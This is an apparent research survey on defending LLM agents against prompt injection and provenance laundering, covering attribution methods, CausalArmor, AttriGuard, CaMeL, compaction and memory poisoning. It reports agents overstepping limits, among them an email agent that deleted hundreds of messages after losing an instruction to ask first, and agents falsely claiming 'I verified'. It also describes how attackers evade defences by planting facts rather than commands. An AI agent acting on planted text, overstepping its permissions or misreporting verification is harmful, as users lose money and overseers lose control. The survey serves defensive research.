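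The agent can reread the web page, whereas an injected vector leaves no text to reread. But the models that Singh and colleagues tested could also reread the sentence about their supposed obsession, and they still failed to identify it as the cause.

Lindsey's prefill experiment is more relevant to planted text because it concerns words in the model's own turn. If a model accepts a prefilled word as intended when the word fits its earlier activations, an attacker may not need access to those activations. An earlier document that mentions bread should also make the model represent bread, which could make a prefilled "bread" seem intended. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a document instead of the vector. The paying agent might more easily accept the inserted sentence "I phoned the supplier" if a web page had already mentioned a phone call.

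In a related experiment, Lederman and Mahowald edited the conversation before the question, replacing the model's reply "Ok" with the name of a concept, such as "Bread". This alone never led the models to report an injected thought. But when they also injected the same concept, Qwen's rate of correct names rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4. The words the researchers had put in the model's turn apparently helped supply the content of its report about its internal state.

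A concept is also very different from a conclusion. These experiments inject single words or simple ideas, and Lindsey leaves open whether the method could work for whole statements. A model that detected the concept "verified" in its activations could not determine from that alone who had verified the account number, or whether anyone had.

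## Tracing an output to the context that caused it

Context attribution tests where a conclusion came from without relying on the model's source reports, stated reasoning or introspection. It removes parts of the context, measures how much less likely the model's output becomes, and scores each part. Unlike a probe, it doesn't look for internal traces of the source. For the paying agent, it could show whether the account number came from the notice, regardless of what the agent reports. Two recent defences use the same idea to decide whether an agent may carry out an action.

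### Removing sentences at random

The obvious method is to remove one sentence at a time, but a long article has hundreds of sentences, and each removal needs another run of the model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove many sentences at once and work out their separate effects by regression. Suppose a model has read $d$ sentences and given the response $R$ to a question $Q$. The method has four steps:

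1. Remove each sentence with probability ½. The vector $v$ records the result, with $v_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ stays and $v_i = 0$ if it goes.
2. Give the model the shortened context and compute $f(v)$, the probability that it would write exactly the same response $R$.
3. Convert this probability to log-odds, $g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit.
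4. Repeat this $n$ times and fit a linear model that predicts $g$ from $v$.

The fit is a LASSO regression, which penalises large weights:

$$\hat{w}, \hat{b} = \arg\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g(v_j) - b - w\cdot v_j\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

The weight $\hat{w}_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. It estimates how much including the sentence raises the log-odds of the response. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, pushes most weights to exactly zero, which is reasonable because usually only a few sentences matter. For 95% of the statements Llama 3 8B wrote when answering questions, at most six sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed individually.

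The method needs few runs because so few sentences matter. That number grows with the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence article. Two sentences received weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.1.

Two measures test whether the scores are any good. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls:

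$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

Here $C$ is the full context and $C_{-k}$ is the context without those sentences. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the other sentences too. It takes new random removals, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain, and compares the predicted order with the real one:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\; \{\hat{w}\cdot v_1, \dots, \hat{w}\cdot v_m\}\right)$$

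where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods on both measures, including one that averages the model's attention.

ContextCite can also attribute a single phrase by keeping the response before it fixed, and it can reuse the same runs for several phrases. One could therefore test separately whether the notice caused the account number and whether it caused the words "I verified".

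The researchers also tested whether the method finds prompt injections that have succeeded. The planted text had the highest score in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on a small model, Phi-3-mini, and in 90 of 91 attacks that an algorithm had optimised against Llama 3 8B. In one of the handwritten attacks where it did not rank first, an article about a pool player contained an instruction to mention 10-ball. The model's answer was ordinary except that it credited the player with success at 10-ball, which was the wrong game. The instruction still ranked in the top three. Attributing only the word "10-ball", rather than the whole answer, would probably have ranked it first, but someone would have to suspect that word already.

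A sentence that nobody planted can also get a high score. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, ContextCite traced the refusal to a genuine sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire.

### Faster scores from attention

Running the model 32 extra times for every response takes too much compute for many uses. Attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one, require no extra runs because the model has already computed them, but they are not always a good substitute. A model has hundreds of attention heads, components that each compute their own weights, and many of them have little to do with where an answer came from. In the ContextCite tests, average attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but badly on Phi-3-mini.

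Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives source $s_i$ the score

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source while the model writes the output. The researchers learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ once for each model, from random removals on a set of training examples. After that, scoring a new response needs no removals. AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove text for every example, at a fraction of the cost. It can also attribute an answer to sentences in the model's own chain of thought.

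In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared ContextCite with three other methods on three models and three datasets. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations, but AttriBoT, which approximates removing one passage at a time, often did better on the top-$k$ drop. On Qwen3 8B, removing the passage AttriBoT ranked first lowered the log-probability of answers about Wikipedia articles by 99.8, compared with 61.7 for ContextCite's first choice. Trinh and colleagues warn that each method tends to score best on the measure that resembles it. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, which ContextCite learns to do, while the top-1 drop is largest for a method that finds the most damaging single removal. A high score is therefore better evidence that a method does what its designers intended than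 that it has found the origin of a claim.

### When two documents make the same claim

Removing one document at a time can miss a document's influence when another document makes the same claim. Suppose a model gives an answer with probability 0.90 when it has documents A and B, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.10 with neither. Removing A lowers the probability by 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, and so does removing B. Both documents seem almost irrelevant, though together they raise the probability by 0.80.

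Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoid this. They add the documents in every possible order and average the gain that each one brings. Document A brings 0.78 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.88 - 0.10) + (0.90 - 0.88)\right] = 0.40$$

B also gets 0.40, and the two values add up to the full 0.80. The figure of 0.02 is still correct, but it measures how much deleting one document would have changed the outcome. Shapley values divide responsibility for the outcome among the documents, which is what someone looking for planted text needs.

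ContextCite removes documents in combination, so it would identify both documents here. If its runs covered all four combinations equally and it used no penalty, each document would get a weight of 2.2 in log-odds. But the linear model would predict a probability of 73% with one document, when the true figure is 88%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to work less well on repeated information for this reason, and suggest checking the linear model's predictions on a few removals not used to fit it.

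The problem gets worse with more copies. If five web pages carry the notice about the bank details and any one of them is enough to convince the agent, ContextCite can detect their effect only when a run removes all five, which happens once in 32 runs on average. There is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs does so. With ten copies the chance is 97%, and each copy would probably get a score near zero. Shapley values would shrink as well, to 0.08 per copy if the ten shared the same 0.80. The natural remedy is to group passages that make the same claim and remove them together, but the software must first recognise which passages do.

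Trinh and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in their tests. They gave Qwen3 32B six passages relevant to each question and used another method, TracLLM, to choose the three most important. Those three alone restored all the accuracy that the full set had added. Removing them from the full set lost only 44% of that gain, presumably because the other three contained much of the same information.

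### When the model already knows the answer

A model's stored knowledge can make a document redundant, just as a second copy would, but it can't be removed from the context. If a model would answer "Paris" anyway, deleting the sentence that contains the answer changes little, so that sentence gets a low score. To test how much this matters, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents, then ran the four attribution methods on the original and fine-tuned versions with the same questions and passages.

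The rankings changed considerably. Agreement between the two versions was only 0.34–0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top of the ranking counts more. Scores generally fell after fine-tuning in the three methods that rely on the probability of the response. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content.

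The researchers then used rules based on the scores to label each passage as stored knowledge or new information. Each question came with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents the model had never seen. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That result is less damning than it looks. The researchers kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so removing the unfamiliar passages may have made as little difference as removing the familiar ones. The labels also record which passages the model had seen in training, not which ones it used for its answer.

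Whether the falling scores are an error depends on how "cause" is defined. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has learned the same fact. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a passage is a cause only if the model needed its information, and this makes the lower score correct. The stricter definition is often more useful for somebody checking a planted claim, because a claim that the model would have made anyway did little harm by being in the document.

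### Comparing the user's request with outside text

An agent's software can run the same kind of test before a payment goes out. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, start from the observation that many defences against prompt injection clean or check every tool result, which takes time and can delete useful information. Their defence waits until the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as sending a message or transferring money. It then removes the user's request and each tool result in turn, and measures the effect on the proposed action $Y$:

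$$\bar{\Delta}_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

$X$ is the text removed from the context $C$, and $|Y|$ is the length of the action in tokens. In ordinary work, the user's request usually has the largest effect. When an injection succeeds, the effect of the request falls close to zero and one outside passage dominates. CausalArmor flags a passage $S$ if

$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$$

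where $U$ is the user's request and $\tau$ sets how cautious the defence is. The default is zero, which flags any passage with more influence than the request.

If the software flags nothing, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, another language model rewrites the flagged passages, with instructions to delete commands and keep facts relevant to the user's request. The software also replaces everything the agent has written since the first flagged passage with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again. Commercial models often don't provide the necessary probabilities, so a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, computes the scores. The scores therefore show what would influence Gemma, not necessarily what influences the agent. In the researchers' tests, substitute models with more than 12 billion parameters still stopped almost all attacks on Gemini 3 Pro.

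The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with text planted to divert them. The table's attack results are for the benchmark's standard attack, a fake message from the user. Completed tasks and time were measured without an attack, and time is relative to the undefended agent.

| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Time |
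|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% | 0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22× |

With the defence, the two stronger agents did 6 to 7 percentage points less useful work, though the attack it prevented seldom succeeded against them anyway. The defence looks more worthwhile against newer attacks. It cut the success rate of one that imitated a software error from 19% to 0.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. PromptArmor, which checks every tool result with a language model, was about as secure but took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as running without a defence.

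Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation and writes new injections to suit it. With CausalArmor, attack success against Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The researchers don't describe the attacker as knowing about CausalArmor or optimising its text against the scores, so the result doesn't show how the defence would do against someone who had studied it.

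They also prove an upper bound on the chance of a successful attack over $T$ steps:

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ is the number of harmful actions available. $\beta$ is how much the agent prefers the right action to any harmful one, in log-probability, without the cleaned passages. $\gamma$ is how much those passages add to that preference after cleaning. With 20 steps, five harmful actions and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the bound is about 0.5%. But the proof assumes that cleaning works, so the bound doesn't cover cases where the cleaning model leaves a false statement in place.

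### Repeating a decision with weaker documents

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, object to deleting tool results, because an agent needs the facts in them. They distinguish actions that the user's task justifies from actions that need more influence from outside text than the task warrants. In principle, the influence of outside text on a tool call $c$ is

$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

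where $p(c)$ is the probability of the call given the real tool results, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is its probability if those results could still inform the agent but no longer steer it. Nobody can construct the second case exactly, so AttriGuard approximates it by rewriting the results and asking the agent again.

A language model rewrites the text in up to three stages. It first turns structured data, such as text laid out like a tool call, into ordinary prose. It then changes commands addressed to the reader into reports of the text's contents. In the strictest version, it also weakens claims that a step is necessary, so "you must pay this fee to continue" becomes a report that the text describes the fee as relevant.

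The agent then repeats its decision with the same user request and the same record of its past actions, but with the rewritten tool results. If the second run produces the same call with the same details, the original call goes ahead. If the tool matches but the details differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent. The real action still uses the original documents, which preserves useful detail. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent that worked only from rewritten documents completed 62% of its tasks, compared with 71% under AttriGuard.

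On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed attacks to 0% on all four models tested. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3 70B and rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each task took about three times as long, and Llama used about twice as many tokens. CaMeL, a defence that makes its plan before reading any outside text, also stopped every attack, but it completed only 37–38% of tasks and took far longer. AttriGuard is weaker on long tasks because every legitimate call has to pass the second run. Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, some of which needed up to 18 tool calls.

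He and colleagues then gave an attacking model a description of the defence, information about which calls it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacks succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.6%) and six on Llama (9.8%). Raising the limit to 500 attempts made no difference to AttriGuard. MELON, another defence, had stopped all the fixed attacks on Gemini in the same cases, but it failed in 82% of them here. This test provides much stronger evidence than the fixed attacks, though the sample is small.

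### False facts inside legitimate actions

Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacking model had learned to drop the command and just mention that the site had more information. Visiting it then looked like a sensible part of the user's task, and the call survived the second run. A planted fact contains no command, so an attacker would not have to remove one.

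The notice about the bank details would probably pass for the same reason. The rewritten text would still say that the supplier's account had changed and give the new number, so the second run would propose the same payment to the same account. Both papers tested attacks that began as instructions, so their low success rates don't show how the defences handle an injected conclusion.

CausalArmor might well flag the notice, because the agent could hardly produce the new account number without it. But the agent would depend just as much on an honest invoice for a genuine number. The cleaning model would then read the notice, and its instructions would give it good reason to keep the number as a relevant fact. Attribution would have correctly identified where the number came from, but not whether it was genuine.

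Some actions are supposed to depend on a document. He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user lets a document decide the action completely, such as working through a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Excluding these tasks, along with attacks that only change what the agent writes, removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. They do cover partial delegation, such as when a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. An email to Carol would then count as an attack, but an attacker who wants the email to go to Bob only has to change the language of the page.

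The scores could still be useful if the company had a rule about sources. If account numbers may come only from its supplier database, a high score for a web page is enough to stop the payment, whether or not the notice is true. Software that tracks data outside the model can enforce such a rule without estimating anything. (Researchers also use attribution scores as rewards when training models to cite their sources.)

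### Influence that has moved into the model's own words

Attribution can also miss a document whose content the model has already restated. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on a document that gives the year of birth, but ContextCite may not detect that dependence because the year also appears in the model's previous sentence. Similarly, once the agent has written "I verified the new details" and copied the account number into its notes, removing the notice may have little effect on the payment.

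CausalArmor tries to prevent this by replacing the agent's earlier reasoning with a placeholder. Without the placeholder, average attack success rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. In one such run, the cleaning model had removed a planted order from a landlord's notice, but the agent's earlier reasoning still accepted that order, and the agent sent the money. But CausalArmor deletes the reasoning only after flagging a passage, and the passage may score too low to be flagged if the reasoning already contains everything the agent needs.

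AttriGuard has a similar gap. Its second run rewrites only the tool results and keeps the agent's past actions word for word, including any reasoning written alongside them. This is reasonable because an agent that started over might take a different but equally legitimate route. But the sentence "I verified the new details" would influence the agent as much in the second run as in the first.

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call the general problem provenance collapse, and trace influence backwards one step at a time. Their method identifies the earlier messages that most influenced a statement. If the model wrote one of those messages, the method repeats the process on that message until it reaches the user or the system prompt. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that fetched the result and looks for the origin of the call's details.

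In one conversation, an airline's agent promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution pointed to the cancellation confirmation, which contained nothing about insurance. The step-by-step trace led to the customer's medical reason for cancelling and the booking record that listed the insurance.

Across four open-weight models, the share of original sources found rose from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models produced the correct answers, which record where the information came from, and people checked a sample. In many of the conversations, the model that did the tracing was not the one that wrote the text. The result is therefore better evidence about the path of information than about what caused the original model to write something. For a planted account number, the path is most of what an investigator needs. It would run from the payment through the agent's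 claim and the web page to the user's request to pay the invoice, so the investigator would have to read the whole path. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a related idea within a single chain of thought, attributing each step to earlier ones.

A more direct test is to remove the notice and let the agent redo everything that came after it. This captures the influence that passed through the agent's own words, which deleting the notice from a finished transcript misses. The test takes a lot of compute, because runs differ by chance and a reliable comparison needs several runs with the notice and several without it. Both this test and the step-by-step trace need the original transcript. If the software has replaced the web page with the agent's summary of it, the trace stops at the summary.

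## How a claim loses its origin in summaries and memory

Agents often replace what they have read with a shorter account of it. Suppose the notice about the supplier's new bank details appears on five web pages, four of which copied it from the first. A research agent summarises the pages, a memory system saves a line of the summary, and weeks later the paying agent retrieves that line. The claim hardly changes, but it looks better supported at each step:

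| Step | How the claim appears | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Five pages say the details are verified | Who verified them, and often which page copied which |
| Summary | "Several sources confirm the new details" | That all five pages depend on one anonymous notice |
| Memory | "Supplier's account changed, new details verified" | That the claim came from the web |
| Payment | The agent enters the new account number | Everything someone would need to check it |

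Researchers call this provenance laundering. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and through whom it passed.

### When five pages have one source

LaunderBench tests whether models notice that several pages share an origin. Each of its 100 scenarios has five pages about an invented subject, so a model can't already know the answer. In one, every page says that a town was founded in 1204, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. For 96 of the scenarios, Jiao and colleagues also wrote a control in which at least two independent records support the same claim, which a merely cautious model would still doubt.

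Seven of the twelve models presented the weak claims as established in 29–96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate and called the year 1204 "widely documented". The other five models (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in 0–5% of cases and still accepted 79–100% of the controls. The seven are mostly older or cheaper models, but companies use such models for routine parts of research. When the six worst models presented a weak claim as established, 79% of their answers cited agreement between sources. These models treated the number of pages as evidence, much as people come to believe statements they hear repeatedly.

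A model can have a low rate without following citations. In another test, Jiao and colleagues wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and varied only whether the citations led to one shared origin or two independent ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims with a shared origin and 93 with independent origins. o3 accepted 12 and 71, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 0 and 50. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 53 and 62, so it had apparently done well on the main test because the original page sounded unreliable. GPT-4o accepted every claim in both versions.

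This test is closer to the bank case, since an attacker writing a notice won't admit to guessing. It is still easier than real research because LaunderBench always shows which page cites which, while real pages that copy a claim often don't cite anything.

### Recognising a weak source and passing that on

GPT-4o recognised nearly all the weak origins when asked, yet most answers based only on its summaries described the claims as established. A model may be able to judge a source but not use that ability when summarising a page. The next model sees only the summary, so it can't recover a warning that was left out.

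Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary prevented nearly all of these errors, but a label helps only if it is correct. GPT-4o-mini labelled 23 of the 100 weak cases correctly, and with its own labels attached it still called 73 claims established. Four OpenAI models had treated most of the weak claims as established, but with labels from Claude Opus they accepted none of them and accepted all the controls.

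The answering models were following the label. Jiao and colleagues confirmed this with a poor labeller that mistook 41 weak cases for independent ones. The four models called the claim established in 159 of 164 answers with a wrong label and in none of 236 with a correct one. The judgement therefore depends entirely on whoever writes the label. This helps a company, because testing one labeller is easier than testing every model that reads its output. However, the experiments covered only one claim at a time, and a real research summary may contain dozens with different origins.

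### Summaries that appear to come from the user

When a long session approaches the limit of a model's context, the software running the model replaces earlier messages with a summary, which developers call compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message, so a model's account of web pages, emails and tool results appeared under the user's role.

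This can defeat security software that relies on roles. Progent, for example, reads the user's request and writes a list of the actions the agent may take. It normally does this once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it write a new list for each request. They did so because agents with a fixed list completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% without one. After a compaction, the summary can take the place of the user's request, and Progent then writes its list from the summary.

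In one test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account number but contained no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The permissions Progent derived from the user's words never allowed a payment to the attacker's account, but those it derived from the summary allowed one in 91% of cases, or 59% when a stronger model wrote the permissions. When the researchers let an agent act on permissions derived from the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

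Better summaries would help only in part. Two newer models flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged planted data. Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness has a general cause. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote it, then

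$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV is the total variation distance between them. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If forged notices resemble real ones so closely that the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 90% of real notices must also accept at least 80% of forged ones. A more capable model can make better use of the differences between the two kinds of text, but it is still subject to this limit.

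Some coding agents discard the roles before they write the summary. They turn the conversation into one long text that marks the speakers with ordinary words, which planted text can imitate. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarising components of nine coding agents. A planted approval ended up as the user's instruction in 87–100% of cases in the five that work this way, and never in the four that keep each message's role in a separate field. Dabirsiaghi works for a security company, Pixee, but the difference is easy to explain, because an attacker who can write any words into a document still can't change the role field.

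The software can also check the summary, because it still has the user's real messages. One program compared those messages with the claims the summary attributed to the user. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. Fei and colleagues avoid this comparison by giving Progent the user's original messages while the agent continues to read the summary. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs with this setup. This approach doesn't help when the user tells the agent to take the account number from a document, because the user's messages then don't show which number is right.

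### From a saved note to an action

Compaction usually affects one session, but long-term memory carries a claim into later ones. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four ways outside text enters memory. An agent may follow an explicit request to remember something, apply a standing policy to save useful information, save a compaction summary, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Attacks through these routes succeeded about half the time on two agent systems. Dash and colleagues also point out that summarising models treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim copied across five pages is more likely to be saved.

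To isolate the effect of losing the source, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came only from a source that could not speak for the user, such as a tool result. For example, the claim that the user lives in Seattle would justify updating the user's profile only if the user had said so. The researchers tested 49 combinations of seven ways of writing memories and seven models. In 48 of them, at least some memories gave the claim more authority than its source allowed. The remaining combination saved none of the unauthorised claims.

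On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, 8.2% kept the right amount, and 74% never reached memory. About two thirds of the claims that did reach memory therefore gained authority. A memory system can look safe because it forgets claims, even if it cannot track their sources.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents the saved claim without its source, along with a task that needed it. The agents took the prohibited action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases and the correct action in 49.4% of the authorised ones. These rates are nearly equal because the agents had no way to tell the cases apart. Mentioning the source in the memory's text lowered unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A label stating what the memory could be used for lowered them to 5.8%, and the agents completed slightly more of the authorised tasks. As in LaunderBench, giving the model a verdict worked much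 better than giving it the information to reach that verdict itself.

A memory can gain false authority without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a case from February 2026. During a compaction, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting, and it then deleted more than two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review.

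Their benchmark contains ordinary records of who may do what in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. In one example, a manager lets an employee order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and later allows only lunches. A purchasing record, which cannot change permissions, then lists the caterer under lunches and refreshments. This wording ends up in the agent's memory, and the agent orders $6,000 of refreshments.

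When models updated structured memories step by step, they recorded false permissions for up to 45.4% of the requests that an agent should have refused. Agents acted on these false permissions in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected only the memory, agents took the unauthorized actions in 1 of 390 trials. Repetition also raised the rate of false permissions in a controlled set of purchasing histories, from 0.5% when nobody mentioned an outdated permission again to 17.5% when two later messages restated it.

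The agents' own records also misled them. When Cerruti and colleagues fed an agent's action log back into its memory, the memory-writing models created 171 permissions that cited only the log, compared with 4 for neutral messages. An agent that finds "paid the supplier's new account" in its log may conclude that somebody approved the account.

Most of these errors came from repeated updating. Agents took unauthorised actions in 0.8% of cases when a model wrote the structured memory once from the complete history, and in 27.7% when it repeatedly updated an earlier memory. Rebuilding the memory from the full history at regular intervals reduced this to 4.3%, but required up to three times as much input text. New errors can still enter straight after a rebuild. In one small test, the rate of unauthorised actions reached 48.1% after just two ordinary updates following the last rebuild.

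### Recording the origin when a memory is written

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that software must record a memory's origin at the moment of writing. Most defences decide later whether to trust a memory, based on what it says or on a reconstruction of what it came from. Louck calls such signals malleable, because ordinary processing can make a memory look more trustworthy without any trusted person having endorsed it. If $D(x)$ is the level of trust that a defence $D$ gives to memory $x$, the defence is malleable when some sequence of these changes, $\tau$, produces

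$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x)$$

where the symbol means "has more authority than". The agent can rewrite outside text as its own note, a trusted tool can return text that an outsider wrote, and several planted items can appear to confirm each other.

Louck's alternative labels each memory by the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. The agent may still read such a memory and mention it in an answer, but can't base a payment on it. A payment requires either two independent trusted sources for the account number or the user's approval of that exact payment.

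A computer check of a small model, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, supports the argument. It found no violation of the rule in any of the 3,270 states the system could reach, but it did find violations when the software didn't record origins when it wrote claims to memory. Louck extends the result to larger systems partly by a written argument.

Software needs to record a claim's origin when it writes a summary or memory only if the original text will be unavailable later. A company that keeps complete transcripts can look up the source afterwards, which is roughly what rebuilding the memory does.

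The label must also be correct, so the software has to authenticate every channel and identify which memory supplied the value in a payment. Louck reads the value from the structured payment request, but some of the tests identified its source memory by matching text, which a determined attacker could evade. An agent might also assemble an account number from several harmless-looking fragments.

In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded against Louck's system, while attacks that disguised a memory's origin succeeded in 47–68% of attempts against the other defences. The tests supplied the correct labels and the system's rule blocked everything with a disallowed label, so this result is less impressive than it looks. A more informative test no longer assumed that the labels could be trusted, and let an attacker control trusted sources. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one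 source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Two sources with the same operator were just as dangerous if the software counted them separately, but harmless if it counted them as one. Five trusted web pages that copied the same notice would raise the same problem.

### Keeping the labels outside the model

Louck's labels are an example of information-flow control, an older idea in computer security. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as programs combine the data. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, state the central rule for memories:

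$$\mathrm{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min\{\mathrm{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \mathrm{supp}(q)\}$$

A claim in memory can have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. Only an event that the software records, such as the user confirming a particular action, can raise that authority. The software ignores any text in memory that says the user has confirmed something. When the agent proposes an action, the software finds the memories that the action's details came from and compares their authority with the action's risk. A memory from a web page is enough to justify reading another page, but not making a purchase. In the researchers' tests, the software allowed no unauthorised high-risk actions as long as the memories' labels were intact.

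The rule has to apply to individual claims. If one conversation contains the user's home address and a stranger's web page, the page shouldn't make the address untrusted. Zhan and colleagues tried giving every memory the lowest authority in its conversation. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did successful authorised ones, because the agents could hardly do anything. When a model instead picked the message that mainly supported each memory and a fixed rule then assigned the label, unauthorised actions fell from 59 to 0 in 350 cases, and completed tasks rose from 139 to 140. The model still had to identify a source, but it could do so while it had access to the original messages.

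*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that applies the idea to a whole task. One model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program for the task. A second model extracts values from outside text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before every action, it checks these records against the company's rules, such as one that allows account numbers only from the supplier database. Neither model can change the records by writing "I verified the new details".

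Such systems protect only the steps they track. In Louck's tests, 84% of direct attacks through memory succeeded against a defence modelled on CaMeL. But Louck assumed that this defence treats everything in memory as clean, so the result mainly shows what happens when labels are lost between sessions. When Fei and colleagues ran CaMeL itself after a compaction, 3 of 36 attacks succeeded, perhaps because the summary had entered as part of the user's request.

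Some defences reduce usefulness much more than others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss for FIDES, a system that tracks labels and hides untrusted text from the planning model when it can. CaMeL lost more usefulness in the AttriGuard tests, where it completed far fewer tasks than AttriGuard did. Strict rules about sources can block legitimate actions even without an attacker. When Cerruti and colleagues deleted every permission that cited anyone without the power to grant it, unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter removed valid permissions that also cited a colleague.

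### Questions that labels leave open

A correct source label doesn't make a claim true. If an attacker takes over the supplier's real email account and sends new bank details, the false details will be correctly labeled "supplier's email". A clerk can also mistype a digit in the supplier database. Requiring two independent sources makes such failures less likely, but nobody has measured how often a company has two for a routine payment. Without a second source, the software has to ask a person, who may approve the payment after reading that the details are "verified".

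A claim from an authorized source can also stop being true. After Cerruti and colleagues applied their filter, false permissions still supported 5.4% of the requests that an agent should have refused. These permissions came from people with the power to grant them, but the memory recorded their scope wrongly or did not record that somebody had withdrawn them.
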